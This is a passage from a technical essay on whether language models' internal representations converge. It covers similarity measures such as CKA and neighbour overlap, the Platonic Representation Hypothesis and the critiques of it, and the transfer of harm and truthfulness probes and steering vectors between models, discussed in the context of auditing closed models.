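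There is a sense in which CKA does measure agreement between probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, assign a value to every text and collect these values in a vector z. For harm, z might be 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. They fit the best linear readout of z from each model, with a penalty on large weights, and multiply the two readouts' outputs together text by text. The sum is

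agreement(z) = zᵀ K_X K_Y z

where K_X and K_Y are tables of how similar each model's vectors are for every pair of texts, adjusted for the penalty. With the simplest penalty, the readout for harmful and harmless labels is just the difference between the two groups' average vectors, the most basic kind of concept direction.

Harvey and colleagues then average over random choices of z, with the values for different texts uncorrelated. After normalising, the result is exactly linear CKA. With a different penalty, it is canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that is unaffected by any reversible linear change.

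CKA is the average agreement between two models' probes across all possible ways to label the texts. Harm is only one of these labellings, and nearly all the others are meaningless. In the 99-of-100 example, agreement is perfect for labels that follow any of the 99 shared features and zero for labels that follow harm. The CKA score is the average over the 100 features, which is 0.99.

Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, but using it instead of the average does not solve the problem. Its value is never above zero, because one can always choose labels that neither model's vectors can reproduce. They also show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees that readouts differ little on average. But readouts can be this similar even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the differences between the models are spread over many dimensions. Procrustes distance is therefore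 the stricter test, but it still guarantees only average agreement.

A guarantee for a single concept is possible if we know how much variance the concept accounts for. Suppose a linear map predicts a target's hidden states from an outside encoder's vectors with a given R², and the target's harm direction accounts for a share s of the variance in those hidden states. The error along one direction cannot be larger than the total error. The map must therefore explain at least

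1 − (1 − R²) / s

of the variance in the target's harm scores. With an R² of 0.99 and a harm direction that accounts for 5% of the variance, that is at least 80%. If harm accounts for 1% or less, the guarantee disappears. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the average direction accounts for about 0.02% of the variance, and R² would have to be about 0.9998 before the formula guaranteed anything. Harm may well account for more than an average direction, but someone would have to measure it.

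If two models contain exactly the same information about a detailed question, they also contain the same information about any broader question that its answer settles. Almudévar and Ortega proved this and tested it on image classifiers, using 100 narrow categories grouped into 20 broad ones. With rare exceptions, similarity was at least as high on the broad categories as on the narrow ones. For example, if an outside encoder and a target contained the same information about which of a dozen hazards a request involved, they would also contain the same information about whether it involved any hazard. The guarantee does not apply in reverse, so the two models could match on whether a request was hazardous but differ on the type of hazard.

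### Which measure bears on which claim

Testing a harm probe on the outside encoder with labelled texts, and comparing it with a text baseline, settles the text claim without a similarity score. High CKA with a model that represents harm well is a poor substitute for this test, as the 99-of-100 example shows.

The most relevant measure for the score claim is how well a linear map from the outside encoder predicts the target's harm score on new texts. This amounts to training an external probe to predict a self-probe's output. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance can suggest which encoders are worth trying. Neighbour overlap has a narrower use in searching for similar cases. If it is high, the texts closest to a request in the encoder are probably close to it in the target too. Average overlap can be high even when overlap for harmful requests is poor, so it should be computed separately for those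 requests.

None of the five scores can establish the decision claim. If a developer retrained only the last few layers of a model to refuse more requests, the hidden states before those layers would not change. Every measure would show a perfect match between the old and new versions at those earlier layers, even though the two versions refused different requests. Stitching an outside encoder into the target comes closer, because the target's own later layers would produce the reply. The stitch would need to be trained to reproduce the target's hidden states rather than be trained on refusals, and the combined model would have to match the target on the disagreement set. Otherwise it might succeed in the same way as the colour model.

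A linear map from the encoder to the target can turn a direction in the encoder into a candidate steering vector for the target, but supporting the control claim still requires testing that vector on the target.

An auditor with black-box access can't compute any of these scores for the closed model or stitch anything into it. At most, she can measure how similar her encoder is to various open models and assume that the closed model would give similar results. That assumption is reasonable only if models trained by different companies on different data represent texts in much the same way.

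## The hypothesis that models come to represent the world alike

Different companies train language models on different data, with different architectures and for somewhat different purposes. In a well-known paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks' representations are nevertheless converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the reality that produced the data.

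Huh and colleagues describe a model by the inner product of its vectors for every pair of inputs (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), and they count two models as alike if these inner products match. Rotating one model's whole space doesn't change its inner products, so it doesn't affect whether the models are alike.

### Reasons to expect convergence

General-purpose models have to do many tasks, and each task rules out some ways of representing text. For example, a model that only sorts reviews into positive and negative can discard almost everything else in them, but not if it must also translate the reviews and answer questions about them. Training on more tasks should therefore leave fewer representations that work for all of them. This argument supports shared information better than shared geometry, because a model could stretch or skew a good representation, undo the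 change in a later layer, and still do every task equally well.

Larger models should also have more similar representations. If one representation is best for a training objective, small models may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Larger models are more likely to learn it, even if their architectures differ. This assumes that the models' objectives have similar optima, which may not be true of an embedding model for search and a chat model that must refuse some requests.

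A very large model could still fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, each with its own representation. But deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen as models get larger, which would further narrow the range of likely representations.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" limits its argument to systems that do many tasks, because a narrow system can succeed through shortcuts. The argument therefore applies less to a safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3 than to the other outside encoders an auditor might use. The paper also acknowledges that convergence has a more mundane cause, since AI researchers have similar goals and tend to build whatever runs well on the available hardware.

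### The ideal case

Huh and colleagues derived what the shared representation would be in one idealised case. They treat the world as a sequence of discrete events, and the model receives one kind of observation of each event, such as a photograph or a caption. Much like an embedding model, it is trained by contrast to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time (positive pairs) from random pairs (negative pairs). It learns to give each observation a vector, so that the inner product of two vectors equals the log odds that the pair is positive, up to a constant.

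Let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations made close together are a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how common each one is overall. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is positive are

[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] × (share of positive pairs / share of negative pairs)

The second factor is the same for every pair. If f(a) is the vector for a, taking logarithms gives

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

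The logarithm on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a and b. It is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance and negative when they do so less often. Suppose "lock" makes up 10% of observations and "burglar" 5%, so the pair would occur 0.5% of the time by chance. If it actually occurs 2% of the time, the PMI is log 4, or 1.39. If "birthday" is as common as "burglar" but occurs with "lock" only 0.1% of the time, the PMI is log 0.2, or −1.61. The learner will therefore give "lock" a much larger inner product with "burglar" than with "birthday".

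Now suppose that one model sees only photographs and another sees only captions. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either, two photographs occur together exactly as often as their captions do. Both models then learn the same table of PMI values, although neither has seen the other's data. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation. (Subtracting each model's average vector first takes care of the constant.)

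Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colours. Vectors learned from how often colours occur near each other in images had roughly the same layout as vectors learned from text, and both layouts resembled the way people perceive colours.

The derivation requires ideal training on plenty of data and observations that preserve all the information about an event. Huh and colleagues point out that real observations lose some of it. A caption may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. This matters less when the outside encoder and the target both read the same text, but their training is a bigger problem. An embedding model's positive pairs are texts that belong together, rather than events that happen close together, as the derivation assumes. The derivation also doesn't cover how a chat model is trained, either to predict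 text or to refuse requests.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by their mutual nearest neighbours on photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks on a visual benchmark had neighbourhoods more similar to one another's than weaker models did. The team then compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The language model processed the captions, the vision model processed the images, and the score was the overlap between their sets of ten nearest neighbours.

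Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. Language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. More detailed captions increased the overlap, as we would expect if short captions leave out information.

But the overlap reached only 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference between the models. When they used CKA instead, they found only a weak trend.

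### Why larger models score higher

Part of the trend came from the measures themselves. In the EPFL article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić says that she and her co-authors started by asking why two random models that have never seen any data should score above zero. Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons, width and depth.

Width is the number of coordinates in a model's vectors. When there are many more coordinates than texts, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Each text is then similar to itself and to almost nothing else, in both models, so their tables of similarities match whatever the models have learned. For unrelated vectors with d uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and n texts, the expected CKA is about

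d / (d + n − 1)

This is 0.80 with 4,096 coordinates and the 1,024 captions in the Wikipedia comparison, and 0.67 with the auditor's 2,000 requests. The coordinates of real hidden states are correlated, which lowers these figures, but wider models will still tend to look more alike.

Depth inflates similarity scores because researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond. They usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of that many noisy scores will be well above the average. In an example with 128 inputs on Gröger and colleagues' project page, width alone gives unrelated vectors a CKA of 0.669, and choosing the best layer pair raises it to 0.825.

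Neighbour overlap avoids the width problem. If two models are unrelated, the expected overlap between a text's k nearest neighbours in one and its k nearest neighbours in the other is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of texts, however wide the models are. For ten neighbours among 1,024 texts, this is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The original score of 0.16 was well above this chance level.

Gröger and colleagues proposed a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the order of the texts in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that its vectors no longer correspond to the other model's. They then compute the highest score across layer pairs again. After several hundred shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

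max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the observed CKA is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which they tested on fewer pairs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap of ten neighbours, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Every pair still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so some global similarity remained, but the evidence that it grows as models improve mostly disappeared.

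The models also didn't agree on exact distances. Most pairs scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that depends on the distances between very close points. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*: models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They named it after Plato's student Aristotle, who put more emphasis on relations between things.

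Bangachev and colleagues trace this pattern to models weighting the same attributes differently. Inputs that share many attributes are neighbours in every good model, but the distances between them can differ from model to model. They also suggest that the link between width and similarity is partly real, because a wider space has more room to keep the directions for different attributes from interfering with each other.

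### From a thousand items to millions

Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which is not very local. In such a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same neighbours simply because there are few other vehicles.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, an open language model. They kept the same 1,024 items but searched for each item's neighbours among one million and then 15 million captioned images.

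| Neighbours counted | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With more images available, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they differ. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but most of the surviving matches in the examples Koepke and colleagues show were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

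When they counted the nearest 1% of items, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that language and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In their view, the "local" agreement was also coarse in the work of Gröger and colleagues, whose study also used about a thousand items.

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. It had not continued on tests of science, general knowledge, logic and mathematics. Recent models scored higher on these tests, but their similarity to DINOv2 was no greater than the earlier trend line predicted for weaker models. The trend did continue to some extent on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

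The results for models that take the same kind of input are more relevant to an auditor, and they differ greatly from the results for image-text pairs. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 even with millions of items. Some of these pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA. But in a separate test on image captions, six language models from several families ordered the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So the gap between images and text is not evidence of a similar gap between two text models. Still, a high correlation on captions of everyday objects does not guarantee a high correlation on requests that differ only in intent.

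### Agreement beyond local neighbourhoods

A second problem with the Aristotelian reading is that neighbour overlap, the main local measure, ignores distances, while global measures such as CKA depend on them. The local and global results might therefore differ because of how the measures treat distances rather than because of scale.

You et al. tested this with a global measure. For each model, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items. A tree on 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees, regardless of the links' lengths. After calibration, all 204 pairs of language and vision models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

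You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed on its length. At one setting, where a 20% difference in length reduced the credit to 16%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell below 6%, and the tendency for larger models to score higher weakened. They conclude that models converge on relations between items at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

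This conflicts with the purely local reading, though perhaps less than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are between nearest neighbours. This may be why the tree score and the neighbour score correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs. A better test of global agreement would count only the links that join distant groups. It would also need a larger collection, because Koepke and colleagues' objection also applies to the 1,024 items that You and colleagues used.

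### Untrained models can look more alike

Shuffling shows what two models would score if their vectors were unrelated, but not what they would score if they processed the same texts without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 for the trained versions.

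Some of the 0.864 probably comes from width, because Usama and Chang used only 800 items and did not calibrate their scores. But the overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435, with chance at about 0.006. Problems with similar wording or formatting probably get similar vectors under almost any weights. Calibration would not remove this agreement, because shuffling the problems destroys it along with every other kind of similarity.

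Usama and Chang take this as evidence that training makes models less alike, which they call the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. That goes a little too far, because Huh and colleagues mainly claim that models become more alike as they become more capable, and similarity could fall early in training and still rise with capability later. Still, the result changes how we should interpret a high score. An auditor who finds an overlap of 0.5 between her encoder and an open chat model needs to know what an untrained copy of the chat model would have scored, just as she needs a text baseline for a probe.

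The trained models were also much more similar in their earlier layers than in their later ones. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. If the same holds for requests, an outside encoder may better reflect how a target processes a request than how it prepares its reply.

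The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), so similarity was not a sign of success either. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

### What identifiability theory proves

*Identifiability* theory is the study of how far a model's outputs determine its representation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a large family of models, the outputs determine the representation up to an invertible linear map.

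The last step of a language model shows how this works. The model scores each possible next token y by taking the inner product of the final hidden state f(x) and a vector g(y) for that token. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If Models A and B give exactly the same probabilities for every text x, then for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

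f_A(x) · [g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)] = f_B(x) · [g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)]

Each token gives one such equation. If the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, we need 4,096 tokens whose difference vectors are independent in both models, meaning that none is a combination of the others. We can then solve the equations for A's hidden state:

f_A(x) = M f_B(x)

The matrix M is the same for every text. It may stretch or skew the space as well as rotate it, so distances and neighbours can differ between the two models. But any linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other.

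These conditions are demanding, because the two models need the same vocabulary, hidden states of the same size, and identical probabilities for every text. The result also covers only the final hidden state. Chat models from different companies don't meet these conditions, and an embedding model doesn't produce token probabilities. In the paper's experiments, however, representations came closer to matching up to a linear map as the models and datasets grew. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) adds that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors behind the data. Two models' representations could therefore match perfectly while both misrepresent the world.

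The theorem also does not extend automatically to models with nearly equal outputs. Suppose the final hidden state is a single number h and the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)). For three harmful requests, Model A has h = 10, 11 and 12, while Model B has 12, 11 and 10. Both models refuse all three with probability above 0.9999, and their probabilities differ by at most 0.00004, but they rank the requests in opposite orders. The proof depends on ratios of probabilities, and when one outcome is very unlikely, the ratio can change a lot while the probabilities barely change. Here, the two models' odds of refusal differ by a factor of about seven on the first and last requests.

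According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), whether similar outputs imply similar representations depends on how we measure both. The paper introduces a distance between output distributions and proves that when this distance is small, the representations cannot be very different. An auditor who sees only sampled replies would have trouble estimating the probabilities of rare outputs, which are what matter in the example above.

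### What an auditor could do with each version

If the strongest Platonic claim were true and the auditor's encoder had the same inner products as the closed model, she could calculate the closed model's harm scores without access to its hidden states. If the probe is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, a request's score is its average inner product with the harmful examples minus its average inner product with the harmless ones. In the two-number example from the start, the harmful request (4, 1) averages 22 with the harmful examples and 9 with the harmless ones, a difference of 13, which matches its score along the direction (3, 1). Since the scores depend only on inner products, the auditor would not need to know how one model's space was rotated relative to the other's.

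Such a close match would establish the score claim, but there is little evidence for it. The best evidence is the high correlation between language models on captions, but that comparison included no embedding models or harmful requests.

If the two models matched only up to an invertible linear map, their inner products would differ and this method would fail. The auditor would still know that any concept she could read from her encoder with a linear probe could be read from the target the same way. But she would not know whether the target used the concept, and she could not work out the map without the target's hidden states.

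Under the Aristotelian version, if the developer had published the target's harm scores for a sample of requests, she could estimate the score of a new request from its nearest neighbours in that sample. This should work well when the new request and its neighbours are equally harmful, and worst when similar requests differ in harm, as the two lock-picking requests might. She would most want to check the cases where similar requests differ.

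If the models shared only broad categories, her encoder would mainly reveal the topic of a request. That could still produce a good AUROC, because the harmful requests in a test set often differ in topic from the harmless ones. She could check for this by testing the encoder on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

Shared spanning trees would be of limited help. To divide the requests into groups, she would cut the longest links in the tree. Which links are longest depends on distances, and You and colleagues found that models agree least on distances.

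Rare words are likely to cause problems under any of these versions of the hypothesis. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models, the comparison most relevant here, on common English words. The two kinds of model shared more neighbours for more frequent words, and the pattern suggested that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency. A word 100 times rarer would then have about ten times as much noise. If this extends to whole requests, an embedding model will be least reliable on requests whose meaning depends on rare words, such as drug slang or the name of an obscure toxin.

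## Carrying concepts from one model to another

A researcher who has found a direction for truthfulness in one model can use it in a second if the two models' representations are related by a linear map. She estimates the map and applies it to the direction. Copying the direction unchanged would fail because coordinates don't correspond between models. Identifiability theory guarantees that such a map exists only under strict conditions. If the mapped direction works in the second model, that is better evidence of a shared concept than a similarity score, which averages over everything the models represent.

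### Fitting a map on neutral text

We need a source model A, where we know the direction, and a target model B. We run the same texts through both and record each model's hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token. Then we look for a matrix M and an offset b that turn A's hidden states into B's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

*Ridge regression* chooses the M and b that minimise

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

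where the sum runs over the texts. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large entries in M, so that the map doesn't simply fit noise. We try several values of α and keep the one that predicts best on texts we left out of the fit.

The texts used to fit the map should be unrelated to the concept. If we fitted the map on labelled true and false statements, it could learn to send any two well-separated clusters in A to the "true" and "false" regions of B, much as Smith and colleagues' stitch sent colours to digits. A map fitted on ordinary Wikipedia sentences can't learn this pairing, so a direction carried through it will work in B only if both models encode the concept along directions that the map already matches.

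We fit a second map, from B to A, in the same way. It is not the inverse of the first, because each regression discards whatever it cannot predict, and no inverse exists if the models have different numbers of coordinates.

### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

A steering vector is a change to a hidden state. If A's hidden state moves from h to h + δ, the corresponding state in B moves by

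[M(h + δ) + b] − [Mh + b] = Mδ

The offset cancels, so we carry a steering vector by multiplying it by the forward map, from A to B.

A probe is a rule for turning a hidden state into a score. To use A's probe w on B's hidden states, we translate those states back into A's space and score them there. Writing N and c for the matrix and offset of the reverse map, from B to A,

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant

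The constant raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map's matrix.

The four requests from the start can serve as an example, with (3, 1) as the direction in Model A. Suppose Model B's first number equals A's first number minus three times A's second, and the second number is the same in both. The forward map sends (3, 1) to (3 − 3×1, 1) = (0, 1). To recover A's first number, we add three times B's second number to B's first. In B's numbers, the probe's score is therefore 3 × (first + 3 × second) + second = 3 × first + 10 × second, so the carried probe is (3, 10).

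| Request | State in A | Score in A | State in B | Score in B with (3, 10) | Score in B with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | 13 | (1, 1) | 13 | 1 |
| Harmful | (6, 3) | 21 | (−3, 3) | 21 | 3 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 5 | (−5, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless | (3, 0) | 9 | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |

The probe rule reproduces A's scores exactly. If we used the steering rule on the probe instead, the first harmful request would score below a harmless one, and the AUROC would fall to 0.75.

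Steering goes wrong in the opposite case. In A, adding (3, 1) to the harmless state (1, 2) gives (4, 3), which corresponds to (−5, 3) in B. Adding (0, 1) to B's harmless state (−5, 2) also gives (−5, 3). Adding (3, 10) to that state instead gives (−2, 12), which corresponds to (34, 12) in A, far from all four requests.

The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. The more a map stretches or skews the space, the more their results differ.

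### Probes travel better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker used these rules to compare how well probes and steering vectors transfer between three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested all six ordered pairs of source and target model on two concepts, making twelve comparisons. The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, which were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half.

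For each job they carried a direction suited to it. The probe was a difference between averages, adjusted for how widely each group spreads, which detects best. The steering vector was the plain difference between averages. They compared each carried direction with the target's own:

probe share = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

steering share = effect of carried vector / effect of own vector

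For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones. Stronger steering has larger effects overall, so the vectors were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

| Concept | Probe share | Steering share | Fit of the maps on neutral text (R²) | Fit on the concept's own texts (R²) |
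|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.13–0.26 |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.23–0.47 |

The probe share was higher than the steering share in every comparison but one of the 12, sentiment carried from Llama to Qwen. A probe share of 81% is good in absolute terms. Qwen's own truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.96, so the probe carried from Llama had an AUROC of about 0.87, without any labelled examples from Qwen.

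But AUROC makes this comparison too favourable to probes. The targets' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, and so close to the maximum of 1, a probe can get much worse before its AUROC falls far. Sadeghi and Becker therefore converted the AUROCs to d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. At these levels, a probe that loses a third of its d′ keeps about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their d′. On this scale, they still beat the steering vectors in all six truthfulness comparisons, but in only three of the six for sentiment.

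Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a share of at least 80% as strong and a share below 50% as weak. By this standard, only one of the twelve comparisons, truthfulness carried from Llama to Gemma, showed a strong probe and a weak steering vector. Two sentiment pairs were strong on both, and the other nine were inconclusive. The comparisons also involve only three models, so an oddity in one model affects many of the results. I consider the advantage for probes likely but not established, which is roughly how Sadeghi and Becker describe it.

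The maps explained about half to two-thirds of the variance on neutral sentences, but much less on the texts that mattered. Some of the lost steering effect may come from poor maps, so these numbers could understate how similar the models are.

The controls show that the two rules matter in practice. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma by the steering rule, the probe share fell from 86–91% to between −10% and 17%. The same mistake lowered the share much less in other targets. A pure rotation fitted on the same neutral texts carried probes about as well as the unrestricted maps in 10 of 12 comparisons, and did worse only for sentiment carried into Gemma.

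A carried vector can also steer the target model without resembling the target's own vector, so a low cosine similarity between the two doesn't rule out transfer. For sentiment, the vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own steering vector, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's own vector seems to lie mostly along directions unrelated to sentiment, since it barely detects sentiment when used as a probe (AUROC 0.63).

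### What a carried probe says about the target

A carried probe is still applied to the target's hidden states. The source model supplies the probe's direction, which was learned from labelled examples. The 81–91% figure is therefore evidence that someone with access to the target can find its truthfulness direction without labelling any examples for it. The figure doesn't support the score claim, which requires predicting the target's internal score from the outside encoder's vectors alone.

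The maps predicted the target's hidden states poorly on the concept's own texts, which is the better evidence on the score claim. The map from Llama to Gemma had an R² of 0.26 on truthfulness texts. By the earlier formula for a single concept, this R² guarantees nothing about how well the map predicts Gemma's truthfulness scores unless the truthfulness direction accounts for more than 74% of the variance in Gemma's hidden states, which is implausible. The map might still predict those scores well, but testing this would require comparing predicted and actual scores directly.

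Sadeghi and Becker also carried a direction for "unknown", which separates questions a model can answer from ones it can't. The labels came from each model's own answers, so the concept is partly private to each model. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer (0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the target's above-chance AUROC, but carried steering vectors produced only 30% to 79% of the target's own increase in abstentions on uncertain errors.

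The carried probe may be detecting the target's private knowledge, since it reads the target's hidden states. But a direction that tracked only how obscure a question is would also score well. Testing the probe on the disagreement set would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Transfers between sizes of one model

Earlier studies transferred directions between models from the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used the two rules that Sadeghi and Becker later adopted, but they trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each would nearly undo the other. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia language model to the 160-million-parameter version worked about as well as one trained directly on the larger model.

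Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that make a model reply in a given language and transferred them between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The vectors worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

They also fed the smaller Gemma's hidden states through a map into the larger one's later layers, which raised the larger model's prediction loss by 39%. Doing the reverse raised the smaller model's loss by only 8%. The smaller model seems to lack information that the larger one's later layers rely on, and no linear map can restore it. An auditor whose open encoder is much smaller than the closed model will probably have the same problem.

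Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Among features that respond to meaning, many transferred very well and many very badly. Harm is a matter of meaning, so success with other concepts is weak evidence that a harm direction will transfer.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also found that steering vectors can keep their effects when a linear map carries them from a small model to a larger one. Their hypothesis covers models that share training data and a tokenizer (the rules for cutting text into tokens). An outside encoder from a different company would rarely share either with the target model.

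### One rotation for thousands of words

The fewer changes a map is allowed to make, the more alike two models must already be for it to work. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tests whether a rotation is enough. It compares vectors that describe how a hidden state affects the model's output, rather than the hidden states themselves.

They built one such vector for each word. Suppose we change a hidden state in the middle of a model by a small amount δ. The later layers turn this into a change of about Jδ in the final hidden state, where J is a table of derivatives called the *Jacobian*. Apart from a scaling factor, a word's score is the inner product of that state with the word's output vector u, so the score changes by

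u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

The vector v = Jᵀu is the direction in which a small change raises the word's score most. The derivatives differ from text to text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged them over up to 256 Wikipedia passages. They included effects on both the next word and later words.

Because these vectors depend on what the later layers do, they come closer than ordinary similarity scores to measuring how a model uses its hidden states. In late layers, the average CKA between word vectors from different families of language model was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words. A good part of the 0.78 comes from the output vectors u, which gave 0.64 on their own, without the layers in between. Models with trained output vectors but random middle layers reached 0.57.

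To carry words between models, they fitted a rotation on the vectors for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words that shared no stem with those 6,000. They did this for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. Halfway through the receiving model, the carried vector made the intended word the model's top prediction 95.5% of the time. The receiver's own vector did so 98.2% of the time, and a vector carried by the best unrestricted linear map did so 91.7% of the time.

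A stricter test is whether the carried vector has the right side effects. Pushing a model towards "lock" should also raise the probability of "key" more than that of "spoon". Murphy and Brostow compared the changes in about 2,500 other words under the carried vector and under the receiver's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of the best map's correlation at both depths. Most of the gap came from the lengths of the models' axes, and adjusting for each model's own spread nearly closed it.

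These correlations compare two pushes inside the same receiver, whose later layers process both. When two different models were each pushed towards a word with their own vectors, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. An open model's response to steering is therefore a rather poor guide to how another model would respond, even if a vector carried between them works well.

### From words to images

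The same method carried words from language models into models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated the difference between them, and added it to the hidden states for a photo of a dog in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then identified the dog as an elephant. They also used pictures made of two photos and added a vector of this kind to only one half. The model identified the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% without the vector.

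The success rate for whole photos was 87%. But rotated GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur near each other and involve no language model, reached 51%. Much of the transfer may therefore depend on which words are related, which can be learned from a large collection of text. GloVe vectors serve as a baseline for carried vectors, much as a text baseline does for a probe.

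With SDXL, a text-to-image model, rotated vectors replaced the object named in the prompt in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors and 43% for GloVe. On a larger set of 229 other objects, the rate for rotated vectors fell to 26%.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which could explain why vectors transfer between them. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only to assign photos to 1,000 numbered categories. Vectors carried over from language models multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20, and the transfer was positive for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model. The classifier's own vectors multiplied the odds by about 700,000. On a logarithmic scale, the carried vectors had 23% of the effect of the model's own vectors, and the figure was 20% when vectors were carried from classifiers to language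 models. Two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so the vectors conveyed the general kind of object better than the exact one.

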